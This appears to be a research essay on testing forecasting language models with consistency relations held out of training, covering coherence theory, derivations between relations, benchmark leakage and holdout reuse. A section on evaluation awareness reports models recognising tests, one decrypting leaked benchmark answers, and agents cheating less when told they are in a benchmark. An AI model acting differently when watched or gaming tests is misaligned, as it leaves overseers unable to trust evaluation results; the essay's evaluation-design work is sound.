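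Training can also make a pass on a held-out relation weaker evidence of correctness. If the model learns to derive all its answers from one internal picture, its answers to the held-out questions share any errors in that picture, so their agreement isn't evidence that the picture is accurate. If coherence doesn't carry over to the held-out questions, those answers keep some errors of their own, and a pass is stronger evidence that they are correct.

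Christiano and colleagues make the related suggestion of examining why a reporter is consistent. If its internal workings show that it searches for a story people would find consistent, that search explains the consistency, so its consistency is no longer much evidence that it is correct. They were more excited about this approach than any other, but acknowledged that it was vague, especially about what would count as a reason for consistency.

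Olsson and, separately, Bovens and Hartmann proved that no reasonable measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherence means a higher probability of truth, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable and other things are equal. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, though, more coherence went with a higher probability in most cases for almost all the established measures. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, dispute the framework itself. Huemer argues for weaker definitions of independence and of a report with no credibility, under which agreement among such reports can make a claim more probable. But his definitions wouldn't help with answers that training has made to agree.

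### Prediction and accommodation

The distinction between trained and held-out relations is similar to the one philosophers of science draw between accommodation and prediction. A theory accommodates an observation if scientists used the observation to build it, and predicts the observation if they did not. Successful predictions seem to support a theory more strongly. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that accommodation provides weaker support only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the data that won't recur.

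On this view, a held-out pass is valuable because it is evidence that the model didn't overfit the trained relations, and so did more than patch them. If the developer had guarded against overfitting in some other way, even a pass on a trained relation would be worth more.

The analogy doesn't extend to the third premise. When a theory predicts the date of an eclipse, the eclipse might not happen then, so a successful prediction favours theories that match the real world. A relation such as the conditional relation holds in every possible world, so passing it can't favour a model of the real world over a model of a coherent but false world.

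Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers on the subject commonly used timing to distinguish prediction from accommodation. Timing would be a poor guide for consistency checks, because a relation that a tester invents after training may still follow from the trained ones, as the double conditional relation follows from the conditional one.

### Evidence from outside the model

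The third premise needs evidence other than the model's agreement with itself. Questions with known answers are the most direct source, but a human simulator will do well on any question that people answer correctly. The most useful questions are therefore those that informed people got wrong before someone established the truth.

Suppose a developer has a set of such questions, which right models pass 80% of the time and all other models pass 10%. In the second column of the earlier table, 720 right models, 630 coherent but wrong ones and 10 patched ones passed the held-out relation. Of these, 576 right models, 63 coherent but wrong ones and 1 patched one also pass the new test, so the chance that a passing model is right rises from 53% to 90%, which no number of further held-out relations could have achieved.

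These questions are scarce, and a model trained on text about the correction will answer them correctly even if it is wrong about questions still in dispute. Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting a small amount of data extremely carefully and withholding some data from the predictor, so that it can't reliably predict what the human evaluators can work out.

Good performance on known answers may also fail to carry over to harder questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods and methods that train a model on easy questions to make it truthful on hard ones. Both were unreliable when some feature was more prominent than truth, when the training examples were unbalanced, or when some questions had no well-defined answer. Combining the two approaches, or combining several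 models, helped only partly.

Outcomes that arrive later don't depend on what anyone believed. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Testers can score the consistency of the answers now and their accuracy once the outcomes are known. Past events provide results sooner, but the outcomes may be in a model's training data, which developers don't always disclose. There may also be no past events similar to the question at hand. Paleka and colleagues point out that few suitable results existed before 2020 for judging forecasts about pandemics.

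When the analysts were right about a question, its outcome can't distinguish an accurate forecaster from one that simulates the analysts, so a tester may need the outcomes of many questions. For forecasts about 2040, the developer also has to assume that a forecaster that beats the analysts over one year will beat them over fourteen.

Training models separately could restore some of the independence that joint training removes. Suppose two models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. But models trained on the same documents may share misconceptions. If shared misconceptions make both models wrong on 20% of questions, and their other errors are independent, they are right only 74% of the time when they agree. Lewis's argument fails in the same way, because false witnesses who have read the same newspaper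 no longer choose from a large number of stories.

*Solving the Riddle of Coherence* treats unreliable sources as answering at random, which doesn't describe a model with a misconception very well. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) considers sources with a systematic bias instead. When sources are biased this way, varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than evidence from a single source, but making the sources more independent does not always strengthen the support further.

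Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. Christiano and colleagues would train a variety of reporters and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering, because a reporter that simulates people raises only the alarms that people would raise. They add that this stops working if the developer rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms or for being different from the others.

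## Choosing which relations to keep out of training

A relation left out of the training objective can still make a poor test. It may follow logically from the trained relations, or resemble them so closely that the model handles it the same way. The test questions may also have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may detect that it is being tested.

### Which relations follow from the others

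Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on negation, paraphrase and "and", and keeps "or" for testing. By De Morgan's law, "A or B" is true exactly when "not A and not B" is false. A forecaster that fully satisfies paraphrase and negation must therefore give

F(A or B) = 1 − F(not A and not B).

Now apply "and" to the events "not A" and "not B". By negation, their probabilities are 1 − F(A) and 1 − F(B), so

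max(1 − F(A) − F(B), 0) ≤ F(not A and not B) ≤ min(1 − F(A), 1 − F(B)).

Subtracting each part from 1 reverses the inequalities:

max(F(A), F(B)) ≤ F(A or B) ≤ min(1, F(A) + F(B)).

These are exactly the bounds that "or" tests, so it adds little once a model is trained on the other three relations. It still adds something, because real models satisfy relations only roughly. The derivation uses negation three times and the other two relations once each, so a forecaster that misses each by up to one percentage point can miss "or" by up to five. The derivation also applies "and" to negated events, which the training may not have covered. When Paleka and colleagues repaired negation, "and" got worse while "or" got better. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because their benchmark applies "and" to A and B rather than to their negations.

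The conditional relation does not follow from these three, because none of them compares a forecast for "B given A" with the forecasts for A and for "A and B". A forecaster that ignores conditions and answers "B given A" with its probability for B can still be coherent in its other forecasts. If it gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, 50% of winning the Senate and 40% of winning both, the conditional relation requires 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.4. The violation score is about 0.03, over the threshold of 0.01. The same forecaster passes the expected evidence check in the benchmark's form, since F(A) × F(B) + F(A) × (1 − F(B)) equals F(A).

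In the other direction, conditional implies a great deal. Let X stand for "A or B". Conditional and paraphrase give

F(X) × F(A given X) = F(A)

F(X) × F(not A given X) = F(B but not A).

The two conditional probabilities add up to 1 by negation. Adding the equations gives F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B but not A), which is the "but" relation. Similar steps yield the remaining six. So a model that satisfied negation, paraphrase and conditional on every question, including questions with a "given" in them, would pass all ten relations. A developer who trains thoroughly on those three has no logically independent relation left in the benchmark.

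Other kinds of question can supply more relations to keep out of training. Paleka and colleagues suggest asking for the probabilities of A and B, and separately asking which is more likely. They also mention forecasts of quantities that can only move one way, such as a sporting record in successive years. The ten relations constrain only probabilities, so satisfying them doesn't guarantee that a model's comparison will match its probabilities or that its forecasts of a record will move only one way.

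### Distance in wording and structure

A relation can be logically independent of the trained ones and still be worded like them. In the 2028 benchmark that Paleka and colleagues released, one "and" question begins "Will both of the following occur before January 1, 2028". A model trained on many questions of this form could learn to lower its forecast whenever the phrase appears. If a new relation used the same phrase, that habit might help the model pass the new relation's check.

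Unfamiliar wording has the opposite problem, since a model may fail because of the words and not the logic. Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in their ordering problems and changed nothing else. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left-right problems, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. A test that used only one pair of words would therefore rank the two models differently depending on the pair.

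As a control, the tester can put a trained relation into the same new wording as the held-out one. If the model fails both, the wording is probably the cause. If it fails only the held-out one, the failure more likely comes from the relation itself.

It also makes sense to hold out related relations together. Conditional, double conditional and expected evidence all use questions containing "given", so training on one teaches the model something about the wording of the other two. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that their test-suite scores fell further when they left out a whole class of tests than when they left out one function, which suggests that much of the score on a held-out test comes from training on related tests.

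### Keeping a relation out of the training data

Textbooks explain all the common probability relations, so the text that models learn from includes them. A developer can keep only the specific questions, and the pressure to satisfy the relation on them, out of training. Knowing the rule isn't enough to pass, because a model that knows that F(A) and F(not A) must add up to 100% still has to give matching answers in two sessions, each without access to the other.

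Training on test items can distort scores more on ordinary benchmarks than on consistency checks, because ordinary benchmarks come with answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) shows that a high public score can mean little. One of its "cheating" models, based on the small language model BART, beat the best model on the leaderboard in nine of ten public tests. On LegalBench, a set of legal problems, it scored 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

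Published questions can also reach a model during the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark's answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A consistency benchmark about events in 2028 has no answers to leak yet, but a forecaster with web search could find its question listed beside the negation and work out both forecasts together, which would defeat the purpose of asking in separate sessions.

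Developers and evaluators have several partial defences:

- **Canary strings.** These are unique strings of characters that authors put in a document so that developers can find it and filter it out of their training data. Anthropic includes one in its BrowseComp post. They work only if developers filter for them and people who copy the questions also copy the string.
- **Withheld answers.** The organisers of GLUE, a set of language tasks, keep the official test answers on their own server. For consistency checks, the equivalent would be to withhold the questions.
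- **Fresh questions.** A program can write new instances for each test. Jiang and Zhai do this, but caution that a model may still be familiar with the program's style or have learned a shortcut.

Even with the answers withheld, developers have used the remaining data both to choose settings and to report results. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known projects that did this. BERT's developers, for example, picked the model that did best on GLUE's development set, and the code for several image models calls its validation data "test".

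### Whether the model recognises the test

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, up from 72% for its predecessor. A model that recognises a consistency check could take more care than it does for ordinary users. For example, it could answer a negated question by working out its probability for the plain version and subtracting that from 100%. It would pass the check, but the result would be evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

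Recognising a test may not by itself change a model's behaviour much. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved the results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative, in which one line was added to a task to say that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, whereas the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The added line also hints at what the benchmark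 measures, so the two papers' results are compatible.

Both experiments concern agents carrying out tasks, so the results may not apply to forecasting. Still, they suggest that a tester should worry most about questions that reveal the relation. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking about SpaceX's value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%, which hardly anyone would ask except to test a model. They avoid such questions by having a language model score how relevant candidate questions are to each other, and keeping the top 200 of 2,000 combinations for each relation. They also write compound questions in ordinary prose, partly because a special format might make a model behave differently.

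Models are less likely to recognise a test built from real requests. Partly for this reason, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes tests that start from recent user conversations with identifying details removed. A consistency tester could take a forecasting question from such a conversation and change only what the relation requires.

### The best tests are also worth training on

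The conditional relation is the obvious one to hold out, because its violation score tracked accuracy better than any other relation's in untrained forecasters and no combination of negation, paraphrase and "and" implies it. But it is also the most useful one to train on, because together with negation and paraphrase it implies every other relation in the benchmark.

Holding the conditional relation out of training has a downside for users. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a recession, a 50% chance of high unemployment given a recession, and a 5% chance of both. The first two forecasts imply a 15% chance of both, so a planner who multiplies them will prepare for three times the risk that another planner gets by asking directly. Training on the relation might fix this, and a developer who holds it out knowingly leaves the contradiction in the model.

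It is uncertain how much the training would improve accuracy, because the correlation was measured on untrained forecasters. Training could remove the contradiction by raising the 5% to 15% or by lowering the 50% to about 17%, and only one of these changes may be an improvement.

### Three policies

| Policy | Cost | Evidence about the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every relation | No held-out test remains | A failure proves an error, but a pass is weak evidence |
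| Keep a fixed reserve | Fixable errors on the reserved relations remain | The same test works for every version, until reuse wears it out |
| Rotate the reserve | New relations or extra training runs | Each relation gives one clean result before it joins the training set |

Training on every relation fixes the most contradictions. It makes most sense for a developer who has other evidence of correctness, such as outcomes that have since become known. If coherence carries over well to held-out relations, passing a check on one is weak evidence of correctness anyway, so the developer loses little by training on it too. But the developer has to hold out a relation at least once to find out whether coherence carries over.

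A fixed reserve lets the developer answer that question and compare versions over several years. It also takes the least work to run, because nobody needs to invent new relations. It suits a developer who has little other evidence and would rather see contradictions on conditional questions than make them disappear without knowing why. In the meantime, the developer can warn users about a known weakness, or repair the forecasts with a separate program and keep the unrepaired answers for testing.

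Rotation eventually fixes the errors. The developer might train the first version on the seven relations without a "given", test it on conditional, then add conditional to the second version's training. After that, no independent relation remains among the ten, so the third round would need something like the comparison check. A trained relation can't simply be held out again, because later versions usually build on the weights of earlier ones.

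In another form of rotation, the developer trains a throwaway copy without the conditional family, tests it, and then trains the released model on everything with the same method. The test gives evidence about the method, though the released model may still differ from the copy. Users get a model with fewer contradictions, and the developer learns whether the training teaches more than the trained patterns. This seems the best option if the developer can pay for a second run; otherwise, a fixed reserve of the conditional family is a reasonable default.

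### How a reserve wears out

Relations kept out of training can lose their value as a test even if the model never trains on them, because developers use the scores on them to decide what to change next.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading a reused holdout can be. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so that no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. They put half of the points in a training set and half in a holdout. An imaginary analyst then selects the columns that correlate with the label in both sets, in the same direction and by more than a small threshold. About 500 columns pass by chance. A classifier built from 500 such columns appears to be over 63% accurate on both the training set and the holdout, but is right only half the time on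 new data.

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program computes it on both sets and compares the two results, with some random noise added to the comparison.
3. If they are close, the analyst learns only that the training result holds up.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the holdout result with noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget.
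5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the same experiment, this prevented the false 63%. In a second experiment, where 20 of the columns did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows no faster than about the square of the holdout's size.

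A developer could apply this method to consistency checks by splitting the conditional questions into a working set and a locked set. The developer can see the violation rate on the working set in detail, but each check against the locked set either confirms that rate or uses up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't depend on where the first estimate comes from, so the working set doesn't have to be training data.

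The guarantee is only that the score on the locked questions will stay close to the score on new questions of the same kind. Suppose a developer tries 40 training methods and keeps the one with the fewest conditional violations, and that method works by making the model evasive. The violation rate will be just as low on new questions, so Thresholdout will correctly confirm it, but the relation will have become a worse sign of correctness.

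### How much reuse hurts in practice

For ordinary accuracy tests, reusing the test set often does little damage. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run they tried 30 settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. On the image task CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same score 48% of the time, nearly always because they had picked the same setting. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

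Training directly on the test data, by contrast, produced accuracies of 98.9% to 100%, so looking at a reserve a few dozen times is much less harmful than training on it. But if a developer tuned the latest version against the reserve and did not tune the first, comparing them is unfair, because the tuning may account for part of the latest version's lead.

Other evidence supports this. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. When researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell, mostly because the new images were different. Models that did better on the old sets generally still did better on the new ones. One possible reason benchmarks stay useful is that models trained on the same benchmark make similar predictions, so many attempts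 amount to fewer distinct ones.

This reassurance may not extend to a set of consistency scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that report several criteria instead of a single score. More criteria give a developer more ways to have the best model so far, and each new best reveals something about the hidden questions. Allouah and Duchi simulated an attacker who submits thousands of random combinations of two language models and then builds a final entry from the feedback. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

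| Feedback to the attacker | Gap between reused and fresh scores | Trials with a false winner |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Scores per task for every entry that no earlier one beats throughout | 8.4 points | 95% |

The gap is the value that 10% of trials exceeded, and a false winner is an entry that comes first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. A developer would make far fewer by hand, though an automated search might make that many. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. A developer can reduce the risk with little effort by having someone else run the reserve and report one overall result, because separate scores for ten relations give the kind of feedback that makes the attack more effective.

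### Fresh and adversarial checks

If a program writes different conditional questions for each test, the developer can't fit the model to the old ones, which removes one way a check can become less informative with use. But the program has to get the logic right, which is hard. Paleka and colleagues found that only the newest language models could write detailed rules for deciding compound questions, and they used a second model to reject questions that didn't fit the relation.

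A tester can also search for instances that the model is likely to fail. Fluri and colleagues ran an evolutionary search on the chess engine Leela, repeatedly altering and recombining the positions with the largest inconsistencies. The search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. They ran it twice with similar results, and the second run found a rating difference of more than 1, larger than any in the random sample.

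Paleka and colleagues propose an adversarial agent that applies the same idea to forecasts. If the agent finds that a model has trouble with double negatives, for example, it could write conditional questions full of them. This is a good way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are because the failure rate depends on how hard the agent searches. The tester therefore still needs a random sample to compare versions. If the developer trains on the failures the agent finds, the relation is no longer held out.

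Neither method makes a trained relation equivalent to one kept out of training. Fresh questions catch a model that has memorised the old ones, but not one that has learned a way of answering that satisfies the relation every time. For example, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes every negation check, so an adversary that can only write negation checks will never catch it, though a single conditional check would.
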